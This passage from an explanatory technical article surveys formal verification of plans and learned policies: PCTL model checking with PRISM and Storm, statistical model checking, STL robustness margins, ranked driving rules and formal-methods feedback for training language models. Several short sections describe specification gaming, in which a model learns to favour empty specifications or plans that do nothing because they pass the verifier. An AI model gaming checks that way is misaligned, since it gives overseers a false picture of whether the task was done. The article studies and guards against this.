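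Simulation advice applies to the quick simulations below the tree and discards runs that break the formula. It is much weaker than selection advice because it would discard the near van's late runs, so the van would appear to be always on time. Selection advice never hides a bad outcome in this way, since it either keeps all the outcomes of an action or removes the action.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues proved that the search still converges to the best value with both kinds of advice if the selection advice can be enforced and leaves at least one optimal strategy in the tree. After n iterations, the expected error is at most proportional to (ln n)/n. The second condition can fail if breaking the formula sometimes leads to a higher value. For example, the near van's shorter average trip may make it the better choice despite the jam, but the advice would exclude it.

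The method was tested on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and loses on touching a ghost. The smaller maze has about 10¹⁶ states. The advice was to avoid ghosts. Each version of the search played 100 games, and the table gives the percentage it won.

| Player | Four random ghosts | Three random ghosts and one that usually chases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 17 | 11 |
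| With selection advice | 25 | 16 |
| With simulation advice | 71 | 27 |
| With both | 85 | 33 |
| Humans | 44 | 24 |

The search with both kinds of advice took about three times as long as the plain search. When the researchers gave the plain search that much time against four random ghosts, it won only 26% of games, so the extra time explains little of the improvement.

Most of the gain came from simulation advice, which guarantees nothing about the chosen action. Selection advice does guarantee safety, but the researchers enforced it for only three steps ahead to save computing time, so the planner could still choose an action that made a loss unavoidable on the fourth step. They also turned the pruning off if no action was safe for three steps. These two limits are why the version with both kinds of advice could still lose 15% of its games.

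*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the all-or-nothing test with a probability. For each action, a probabilistic model checker calculates the best achievable chance of staying safe over the next few steps, and the search keeps only the actions whose chance is at or near the highest. This still works when no action is completely safe. To make the calculation feasible, the paper leaves the pellets out of the safety model, which reduces it from 10¹⁶ states to 10⁷.

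Even so, the calculation was too slow to run at every node, so they applied it only to the immediate decision. They then trained a neural network to imitate the calculation. A player following the network's advice alone survived 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the exact calculation. The network is fast enough to use throughout the tree, but it can allow an action that the model checker would have ruled out.

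## How is the probability of meeting a requirement computed?

A CTL check rejects the near van because a jam can happen, however rare jams are. A dispatcher who can accept a small risk needs to know how large the risk is. Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. It keeps the model's transition probabilities and replaces "all paths" and "some path" with the probability that a path satisfies a property.

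A typical PCTL formula is P≥0.95[F(dropped off ∧ time ≤ 30)]. It holds in a state if the paths from that state that include an on-time drop-off have a total probability of at least 0.95. Replacing P≥0.95 with P=? turns the formula into a query that returns the probability itself. F and U can also have a step limit, so P=?[F≤200 empty] returns the probability that a store runs out of stock within 200 steps.

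An MDP gives probabilities for the outcomes of each action but not for the choice of action, so the probability of a path depends on the policy. PCTL tools therefore compute both the probability that the property holds under a given policy and the highest and lowest values that any policy could give that probability.

### One policy: the induced Markov chain

A policy π picks one action in every state, which leaves only chance. The result is the induced Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are

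P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′)

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching a set of target states from s. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a target state.
- x(s) = 0 if no path from s leads to a target state.
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) in every other state, summing over the successors s′.

For the near van and the target "dropped off and time ≤ 30", this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. For the far van it gives 1.

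Loops make the equations depend on each other. Suppose the robot with the slippery object succeeds on 70% of its attempts. After a slip, there is an 80% chance that the object stays within reach and the robot can try again, and a 20% chance that it rolls away for good. Let t be the state before an attempt and d the state after a slip:

x(t) = 0.7 + 0.3 · x(d)

x(d) = 0.8 · x(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t) = 0.7 + 0.24 · x(t), so x(t) = 0.7 / 0.76 ≈ 0.921. The robot therefore eventually holds the object with probability 92.1%, counting paths that go round the loop any number of times first. With a limit of three steps, which allows two attempts, the probability is 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.868.

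The program has to find the states with x(s) = 0 before it solves the equations. Otherwise, for the van that never drops off its passenger, the third rule would only give x(c) = x(c), which any number satisfies.

If the object never rolls away, then x(d) = x(t) and x(t) = 1. The CTL formula AF held is still false because the slips could continue forever, but the probability of n slips in a row is 0.3ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The plan therefore satisfies P≥1[F held] without the fairness assumption that CTL needed. More generally, in a finite Markov chain, P≥1[F goal] holds exactly when the plan is strong cyclic.

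### The best and worst policies

The program finds the highest probability that any policy can achieve, Pmax, by working out the sum for every action in a state and taking the largest result, as in the bounds for partly explored models. For the lowest probability, Pmin, it takes the smallest result. In the two-van problem, Pmax is 1 and Pmin is 0.9. A threshold formula on an MDP has to hold for every policy, so P≥0.95[F(dropped off ∧ time ≤ 30)] is false on the whole domain even though sending the far van satisfies it. To learn whether any policy meets the threshold, the dispatcher has to compute Pmax.

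This calculation avoids checking every policy individually. A model with 700 states and 25 actions in each has 25⁷⁰⁰ policies that depend only on the current state, which is more than 10⁹⁷⁰. Without a step limit, at least one of these policies achieves the best probability of reaching a target. With a step limit, the best action can also depend on how many steps are left.

### PRISM and Storm

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker with its own modelling language, which Storm, another checker, also reads. The two vans take a few lines:

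```
mdp
module vans
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [near] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [far]  s=0 -> 1:(s'=3);
  [stay] s>0 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "ontime" = s=1 | s=3;
```

Each command gives an action, the states where it is available, and its outcomes with their probabilities. The query Pmax=? [F "ontime"] returns 1.

Exact checking requires the full list of transitions, which doesn't fit in memory for large models. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on a task in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP had about 1.08 million states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB.

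Methods called "exact" can also give inexact results, because solvers often iterate only until the values stop changing noticeably. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷, fails permanently with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise repeats. The true probability of success is 0.5. A program that starts from 0 and stops when a round changes the values by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop after one round and report 10⁻⁷. Keeping a lower and an upper bound on the probability, as in partial exploration, prevents this error.

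### Checking learned policies

A policy learned by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network, trained by trial and error to collect reward. Gross and colleagues built a tool, COOL-MC, to check such policies. Starting from the initial state, it queries the network for an action, adds that action's possible outcomes to the chain, and repeats this for each new state. Storm then checks the chain. COOL-MC doesn't analyse the network itself, so it works for any architecture, but the policy has to choose from a finite set of actions and depend only on the current state. A policy with memory would need its history added to the state.

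On the obstacle task, the learned policy's chain still had a million states but only 29.3 million transitions, and Storm could check it. Building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226, so querying the network and expanding states took most of the time. The check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

Three papers from 2026 apply the tool to more practical problems. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. *COOL-MC* (2026) covers platelet orders for a Dutch blood bank, and *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) covers the maintenance of three bridges that share a budget.

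| | Sepsis | Platelets | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the MDP | 717 | 1,684,220 | 156,579 |
| Transitions in the MDP | 112,821 | 20,369,593 | 50,915,203 |
| States in the policy's chain | 717 | 5,209 | 27,856 |
| Transitions in the policy's chain | 35,045 | 41,987 | 227,468 |
| Event | patient survives | stock runs out within 200 steps | a bridge fails within 20 years |
| Probability under the learned policy | 87.51% | 2.9% | 3.55% |
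| Best possible probability | 87.51% | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

The platelet policy reaches only 0.3% of the model's states, while the sepsis policy reaches all of them. How much memory the method saves therefore depends on the policy, and a user can't know this before building the chain.

Almost all of the blood bank's 2.9% risk was avoidable in the model, as the optimum in the last row shows. Without that comparison, the risk might look reasonable. However, the optimum is for stockouts alone, whereas the training penalised both shortages and expired platelets, so some of the gap may come from wasting fewer platelets. The 3.55% for bridges isn't an estimate for real ones, because the deterioration rates are partly invented.

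The sepsis study applies both PCTL queries to one model. The probability of survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.51% under the best, so the choice of treatment can change it by about 24 percentage points. No policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 44.28%. The learned policy matches the optimal result, but Gross first trained the network to copy the optimal policy that Storm had computed, and then, during further training, replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The match is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning would have found the optimal policy without this help.

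Gross also tested which inputs the policy relied on. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy works perfectly in the model but might not work for patients unlike those in the data, and the survival probability alone wouldn't reveal this.

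"Until" queries can show how a failure happens. In the platelet model, the query P=?[stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty] gives a 1.5% probability that stock runs out without first falling below five units, which is about half of the total stockout risk. The paper concludes that staff would have advance notice of the other half. But that half includes runs where stock fell below five units weeks earlier and then recovered, so fewer than half of the stockouts may come with a useful warning.

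The policy can also be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a prompt and convert the model's reply into an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The guarantee applies only to the specific prompt, model, seed and program that reads the reply, so rewording the prompt would require a new check. The open-source models they tested generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

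### When the model's own text is the random process

When the language model's random seed is fixed, the environment is the only source of randomness. Without a fixed seed, the model's output is also random, because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The text so far can serve as the state of a Markov chain, with one transition for each possible next token. The full chain would be enormous because a vocabulary has thousands of tokens.

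Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. The remaining probability goes to an end state. Even so, one check of five tokens from Mistral-7B produced 260,351 states and took more than 13 hours.

One test by Gross and colleagues measured how likely a model was to continue the opening words of *Lolita* with text close to the original. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, the probability after five tokens was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. These are lower bounds, because text the chain leaves out might also match the novel. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, five steps keep 0.9⁵ = 59% and leave 41% unexamined. The true values could then range from 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B and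 from 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B. Since these ranges overlap, the test doesn't prove that the larger model copies more. Gross and colleagues don't report how much probability went to the end states.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) reports the probability of the discarded branches and uses it to calculate a guaranteed range. If the requirement holds with probability 0.88 in the chain, and discarded branches that might have satisfied it have a total probability of 0.05, the true probability lies between 0.88 and 0.93. To narrow the range, the program expands the most probable discarded branches.

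They applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part, choosing operations such as milling, drilling and grinding. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, so they could build a chain for every part in the test set. One version of the planner scored 100% on that set when it always took the most likely next token. The chains showed that it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which it would sometimes produce if it sampled tokens instead. Some of those plans may be fine, since a part can usually be made in several ways, but the accuracy score doesn't cover them.

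When the event is a violation, such as a finishing step that comes before the part has been shaped, a lower bound above zero on its probability proves that the planner can produce a plan with that violation. A lower bound of zero doesn't rule this out, because the violation may be in a discarded branch.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times instead of building the chain. It evaluates the formula on each run and uses statistics to bound the error of the result. The runs have to be independent and follow a fixed policy. Counts from a search tree don't meet these conditions, because the search tries some actions far more often than others.

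Suppose n runs produce no violation. If the true violation rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. If 20 simulated trips of the near van all arrive on time, the dispatcher can rule out a 20% risk of lateness but not the true risk of 10%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 simulated trips, all on time.

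When some runs do violate the formula, the natural estimate is the share that did. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this share is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the violation rate is below 5% | 59, all clean |
| Show that it is below 1% | 299, all clean |
| Show that it is below 0.1% | 2,995, all clean |
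| Estimate any probability to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Estimate any probability to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Estimate any probability to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible probability. If the true probability is near 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,460 runs for a precision of 0.01.

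None of these numbers depends on the size of the model. A simulator of a whole city's traffic needs the same 18,445 runs as the two-van model, which is the main reason to use simulation when exact checking runs out of memory. Simulation is a poor choice for very rare events. Under the best platelet policy, it would produce one stockout in about 3.2 billion runs on average, whereas Storm computed the probability directly. Simulation also can't settle a liveness property that has no step limit, because every simulated run is finite.

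The user has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a policy breaks a rule in exactly 1% of runs, and its developer repeats the 299-run test with fresh runs until a batch has no violations. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having none, so the chance of getting at least one such batch within five tries is about 22%. Reporting only that batch would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

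Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied the method to neural networks under the name deep statistical model checking. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that the network chooses the actions and a formal model of the task supplies the outcomes. The network can be a black box, but someone has to write the model. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes their test problem, in which a car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. In this problem a violation is a crash, which a program can recognise in a finite run.

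Like the bounds for partly explored models, exact and statistical results both inherit any errors in the model's probabilities.

### Exact results as an answer key

Exact probabilities can also be used to check other systems' answers. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested whether language models understand a planning task well enough to explain decisions in it. An explanation such as "the agent went left because down was riskier" depends on facts that Storm can compute. For each state, they calculated the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, both overall and after each possible first action, and the lowest achievable risk of entering an unsafe state.

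They then asked three language models questions about seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a job-scheduling task. The models had to name the best or worst action, rank all the actions, estimate the chance of success, or identify the safer of two states. A program compared the answers with Storm's results. It also selected difficult cases, such as states where only one of many actions was best.

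| Answers from | Difficult cases | Randomly chosen cases, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The smallest model did worse than guessing on the difficult cases and about as well as guessing on the others. Gross and Spieker conclude that it commits to wrong answers when a question is hard, but the evidence for this is weak. In four of the environments, every score for picking the safer or the more promising of two states is exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each score rests on a single question. Each of these scores still counts as much toward the average as a score from 20 questions. Without those eight scores, the small model averages 0.50, above random guessing at 0.47.

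The two larger models' lead is too big to disappear in this way, but it varies a lot between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, a classic that was probably in its training data. On job scheduling, which is closer to a dispatcher's work, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 for guessing.

Gross and Spieker suggest that such scores indicate how far to trust the same models' explanations when there is no formal model to check them against. The job-scheduling result is a reason for caution, since a model can have a high average score across puzzles and still answer at near-chance level on the task that matters. A correct answer about the best action also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the policy may have chosen that action for a different reason.

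## How is the size of a violation measured?

A probability of violation counts a passenger who arrives one minute late the same as one who arrives three hours late, and so does a CTL verdict. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object that a yes-or-no answer to "x is at most c" can't distinguish a value just above c from one far above it, or a value just below c from one far below it. The difference matters because measurements are noisy and the constants in models and formulas are often guesses. If a plan misses its deadline by a few seconds, a slightly different plan may meet it.

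A margin, which the literature calls robustness, is a signed number that shows by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. The paratransit explainer reports delays, which are margins with the sign reversed.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that change over time, such as position or temperature. Its basic facts are inequalities, and its temporal operators can carry a time interval, so F[0,30] p means that p holds at some moment in the next 30 minutes. As in LTL, each formula applies to one run at a time, and there are no path quantifiers. Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a close relative with the same kind of time intervals. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined margins for MTL, and Donzé and Maler restated the definition for STL:

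| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G φ | the smallest margin of φ over the interval |
| F φ | the largest margin of φ over the interval |

For each moment at which ψ might become true, the program takes the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's smallest margin before it. The margin of φ U ψ is the largest of these values.

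In the van rule, G(dropped off → time ≤ 30), "dropped off" has no numerical scale, so its margin is +∞ when it is true and −∞ when it is false. The implication means "not dropped off, or time ≤ 30", so its margin is +∞ until the passenger is dropped off and 30 minus the arrival time afterwards. The near van therefore has a margin of +8 without a jam and −11 with one, while the far van has +2 either way.

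| Van | Mean margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−11) = +6.1 | −11 |
| Far | +2 | +2 |

The near van has the better mean margin, but the far van is better in the worst case. Taking the mean offsets late arrivals with early ones, which is reasonable only if a passenger gains as much from arriving a minute early as they lose from arriving a minute late. Counting every positive margin as zero before averaging gives the expected lateness instead, which is 1.1 minutes for the near van and 0 for the far van.

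A plan can get the best possible margin without completing its task. The van that never drops off its passenger has a margin of +∞ on this rule. Adding "and F dropped off" to the formula, which requires the drop-off to happen eventually, reduces the margin to −∞.

### What a margin guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved two facts that make the margin more than a convenient score:

- If the margin is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it.
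- If a second run differs from the first by less than the size of the margin at every moment, both runs get the same verdict.

The second fact holds because if no input changes by more than d, neither the minimum nor the maximum of the inputs can change by more than d. Reversing a sign doesn't enlarge a change either. A disturbance of size d in the basic inequalities can therefore move the final margin by at most d, so a margin larger than d can't cross zero. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states a more general version, in which the margin changes at most in proportion to the disturbance in the underlying signal.

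Any delay of less than two minutes therefore leaves the verdict for the far van unchanged. The CTL check passed the same van but did not show how little time it had to spare. The theorem does not give the probability of a longer delay.

A requirement with a margin of exactly zero may be either satisfied or violated. For example, when x equals c, both "x ≤ c" and "x < c" have margin zero, but only the first is true.

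The computed margin can also understate how much disturbance a run can tolerate, which is an error on the safe side. Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and must always be in at least one of two zones, one from −1 to 2 and the other from −2 to 1. It is 1 unit from the nearest edge of each zone, so the "or" rule gives a margin of 1. But together the zones cover −2 to 2, so the robot would have to move 2 units to violate the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas showed that the computed margin is exact when a run satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always".

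One simulation with a large enough margin can stand for many. If every run from a nearby starting point stays within a distance δ of the simulated run, and the margin is greater than δ, all those runs satisfy the formula. The same idea helps with quantities that change continuously between recorded states, like those the plan validator VAL has to handle. If a signal can't change by more than the margin between two samples, it can't break the rule unnoticed between them. (For formulas with time limits, the samples must also be close enough together to respect those limits.)

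The guarantee covers disturbances in a signal's value but not in its timing. In the van model, the margin is in minutes because the clock is part of the state. Suppose the rule is instead F[0,30](distance to clinic ≤ 0.1 km). Two vans that arrive at minutes 22 and 29 both reach distance 0, so both have a margin of 0.1 km, although a two-minute delay would make only the second one late. Donzé and Maler define a separate time margin, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. If both vans stay at the clinic, it is 8 minutes for the first and 1 minute for the second.

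### What the minimum leaves out

Under "always", the margin depends only on the worst moment. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with the example of a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. In one manoeuvre the car returns to its lane, and in another it never does. The car's greatest distance over the line is the same in both, so they have the same margin for "always stay in the lane".

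For the same reason, repeated violations count only once. A route that delivers one passenger 11 minutes late gets the same score as a route that delivers five passengers 11 minutes late.

The minimum also compares quantities in different units. Suppose a van has two minutes to spare on a deadline and passes a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare. The margin for "both rules hold" is 0.4, from the cyclist rule. If the engineer records distance in centimetres, the cyclist margin becomes 40 and the overall margin becomes 2, from the deadline. Changing units can't turn a pass into a failure, because it doesn't change any signs, but it can change which of two plans scores higher.

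Averaging over time is one way to fix the first two faults. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) proposed an averaged margin for a controller that replans as it runs. If the formula contains no "or", choosing the best actions becomes a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extended averaging to continuous time.

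A plain average of the margins can be positive even when a requirement has failed. For example, margins of +8, +8 and −11 average to about +1.7. More careful averages, including those that Halder and colleagues compared, keep the sign correct but can still understate a violation. In one example, a run violates one requirement by 100 and satisfies another by only 0.1. The averaged margin for "both hold" is −50, so barely satisfying the second requirement halves the measured violation.

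Halder and colleagues instead combine size and duration inside each basic inequality and keep the ordinary minimum everywhere else. At each moment of a violation, their measure adds the violation's current size to a weight times the fraction of the plan for which it continues. With a weight of 1, a car that is 1 metre outside its lane scores a violation of 1.2 if it stays there for a further fifth of the plan, and 1.8 if it stays for a further four fifths. The measure therefore gives the two overtaking manoeuvres different scores. But it doesn't count repeated violations, because the outer minimum keeps only the worst one.

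Dividing each margin by a typical value for its rule removes the units. A deadline margin of 2 minutes out of 30 becomes 0.067, and a distance margin of 0.4 metres out of a required 1.5 becomes 0.27. But an engineer still has to choose the typical values, and that choice determines how many centimetres count as much as a minute. Choosing the weights in a weighted sum requires the same judgement. Halder and colleagues note that good weights depend heavily on the traffic situation, so weights that work on a motorway may be wrong at a junction.

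### Ranked rules for driving

To score a driving plan, a program needs the traffic rules as formulas. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses rules for dual carriageways in LTL and evaluates them on a public dataset. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists other rules for interstates, intersections, safe distances and overtaking, which researchers have translated by hand from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the German road code. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their interstate rules in MTL, which, unlike LTL, can limit how long something lasts.

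These rules can conflict, such as when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The planner compares two plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Ranking the rules this way avoids having to decide how many metres outside the lane are worth a minute of progress.

With exact margins, ties almost never happen. Violations of 3.005 and 100 on two rules beat violations of 3.006 and 2, because the first rule decides the comparison by 0.001. Halder and colleagues therefore sort each violation into a small number of levels, with 0 for no violation. For the broken-down vehicle, they rank avoiding collisions above making progress, and progress above staying in the lane:

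| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column combines the levels into a single score that preserves the ranking of the rules. Each rule gets its own block of binary digits, here one for collisions, three for progress and two for the lane, so the score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. Violations of lower-ranked rules can never add up to one level of violation of a higher-ranked rule. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise the score in one run, whereas the usual method solves a separate problem for each rule.

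Coarse levels can change which plan the planner picks. If two plans fall into the same level on an important rule, the less important rules decide between them, and the planner may pick the one that breaks the important rule more. Halder and colleagues found this in a test with eight ranked rules and five levels of violation for each. The planner broke the second rule more than it had to and satisfied the third, which it would have broken under an exact ranking. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the average excess violation fell as they added levels.

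They also wrote 12 ranked rules for CommonRoad, a benchmark collection of traffic scenarios. The car's physical limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Staying in the lane is sixth, right of way at intersections is seventh, and keeping to the schedule is last. The first two rules are pass or fail, and the other ten have 31 levels of violation each, so the combined score fits in 52 bits.

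A strict ranking can lead to choices that engineers may not want. If two plans tie on the first five rules, the planner will enter an intersection against another car's right of way rather than violate the lane-keeping rule by a single level. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, allow some rules to remain unranked relative to each other. An engineer then doesn't have to invent an order between lane-keeping and right of way, but the planner may have several plans left, none better than the others.

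Halder and colleagues use their planner only when an ordinary planner can't satisfy every rule and an attempt to repair its plan has failed. Because the resulting plan breaks a rule by design, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Training on margins

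Since a margin is a number, a training program can try to increase it. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model flew a simulated quadcopter through warehouses, visiting target regions in a given order. Each flight also had an STL rule about the quadcopter's position.

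The paper compares several kinds of training. The first imitated flights that had satisfied the rule. The second also rewarded satisfying the rule by a larger margin, using a smooth approximation of the minimum and maximum. Logic-VLA, the paper's own method, started with imitation and then trained on pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, where one flight satisfied the rule and the other clearly violated it. The table covers 600 flights per method, with rules that had appeared in training.

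| Training | Rule satisfied | Mean margin | Worst margin | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not given the rule | 41.3% | −0.35 | −9.11 | 90.5% |
| Imitation | 61.7% | 0.49 | −5.09 | 87.2% |
| Imitation and margin | 76.2% | 1.62 | −5.72 | 68.5% |
| Imitation and margin, double weight | 78.8% | 2.33 | −5.79 | 45.0% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 | 89.0% |

Doubling the weight on the margin produced the highest mean margin, but the drone completed fewer than half of its tasks. Extra margin still increases the reward after a flight satisfies the rule, so training pushes the drone further from the limit than the rule requires. Logic-VLA had a much lower mean margin, but its flights satisfied the rule more often and its worst violation was far smaller. As with the two vans, the order of the last two methods reverses when they are ranked by worst case instead of mean. The worst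 margin is less stable than the other figures because it comes from a single flight out of 600.

The table gives compliance and task completion separately, although a useful flight needs both. For Logic-VLA, the two rates imply that between 71% and 82% of flights achieved both. With the double-weight margin, the range is 24% to 45%, so Logic-VLA is better even in the least favourable case. Its advantage also held for rules whose structure did not appear in the training data. It satisfied 82.0% of these rules and completed 87.5% of the tasks. But about one flight in five broke its rule, so each plan still needs to be checked after this kind of training.

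### Counting satisfied rules

Language models write plans as text or code, where there is no natural way to measure how far a plan is from violating a rule such as "don't turn right while a pedestrian is there". A simpler score is the number of rules the plan satisfies.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) used this score to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on driving tasks. The model wrote several lists of steps for each task, such as turning right at a traffic light. A program converted each list into a small state machine, combined it with a model of the road, and used a model checker to test the result against 15 traffic rules. Of any two lists for the same task, the one that satisfied more rules was marked as preferred, so no person had to judge them. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model on about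 3,000 such pairs, making preferred lists more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The share of satisfied rules rose from 60% to over 90%, and results also improved on tasks left out of training. Before training, the model's plan for a right turn was to check for cars from the left, then check for pedestrians, and then turn. The model checker found that a car could arrive during the pedestrian check. After training, the plan was to make both checks together, which satisfied all 15 rules. Yang and colleagues also ran plans in a driving simulator and found improvements on the five rules they reported. But training and testing used the same rules, so the results don't show that the model would follow new ones.

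Counting violated rules gives every rule the same weight, so a plan that fails only the rule about stopping for pedestrians beats a plan that fails two minor ones. Ranking the rules by importance would prevent this. A count also ignores how likely each violation is. It can also favor doing nothing, because a plan whose only action is to stop satisfies all five of the paper's example rules.

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues replaced the count with a pass-or-fail test. They kept only robot programs that satisfied every rule and trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate them. With 100 examples and three driving rules, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by more than 50%, to nearly 100%. On other robots and tasks with different rules, it rose by 30% on average, which suggests that the model had learned something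 more general than the three rules.

However, on the driving tasks, putting one worked example in the untrained model's prompt did as well as the training, so training is mainly useful when nobody can supply a good example. The pass-or-fail test has the same weakness as the count. All three driving rules restrict when the robot may move or stop, so a program that issues no commands satisfies them, and the selection step doesn't test whether a program completes its task.

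*SpecRL* (2026) guards against this when training models to write specifications for computer programs. An empty specification that passes the verifier can earn more reward than a meaningful one that fails, so a model may learn to prefer empty ones. *SpecRL* therefore gives trivial specifications a reward of zero. For a planner, the equivalent is to require the goal along with the safety rules. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for models that translate planning problems into PDDL. Its preference labels come entirely from automated checks, which reward a translation for being well formed, being solvable, and leading to plans of similar quality to those from a reference version.

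## How well does checking work on plans written by language models?

A language model usually writes a plan as a list of steps in English or as a short program. A model checker can't read either one, so a translator first has to turn the plan into states, transitions and labels. The translator can be another language model, ordinary code, or a simulator that records what the agent did, and the results depend heavily on which it is. If the translation is wrong, the checker gives a correct answer about a different plan from the one the language model wrote.

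### When a language model writes the model

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate a task and a plan from English into a Kripke structure and an LTL formula for the goal. The structure is written in the input language of NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, which then checks it against the formula.

In their encoding, each fact becomes a Boolean variable with an initial value. Each action becomes a conditional update, with the preconditions as its guard. A variable called `stage` keeps the actions in order by moving from s0 to s1 and so on, and each update can happen only at its own stage. For the trip to the clinic (drive to the stop, board, drive to the clinic, alight), the variable for "passenger aboard" would look like this:

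```
next(aboard) := case
  stage = s1 & van_at_stop & passenger_at_stop : TRUE;
  stage = s3 & van_at_clinic & aboard : FALSE;
  TRUE : aboard;
esac;
```

The last line keeps the old value at every other stage. The goal becomes F(goal), which here is F(passenger at clinic). If the plan leaves out the first drive, the guard on boarding is false, the passenger never gets aboard, and the formula correctly fails.

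However, F(goal) is weaker than the plan validator VAL's test because it doesn't require every action to be executable or the goal to hold at the end. Suppose the plan adds a fifth step, driving from the depot to the stop, when the van is already at the clinic. The step's guard is false, so the step does nothing and F(goal) still holds. F(goal) also holds if the van takes the passenger to the clinic and then back home. A stricter encoding would test the goal at the final stage and add an invariant for each action, such as G(stage = s1 → van at stop ∧ passenger at stop).

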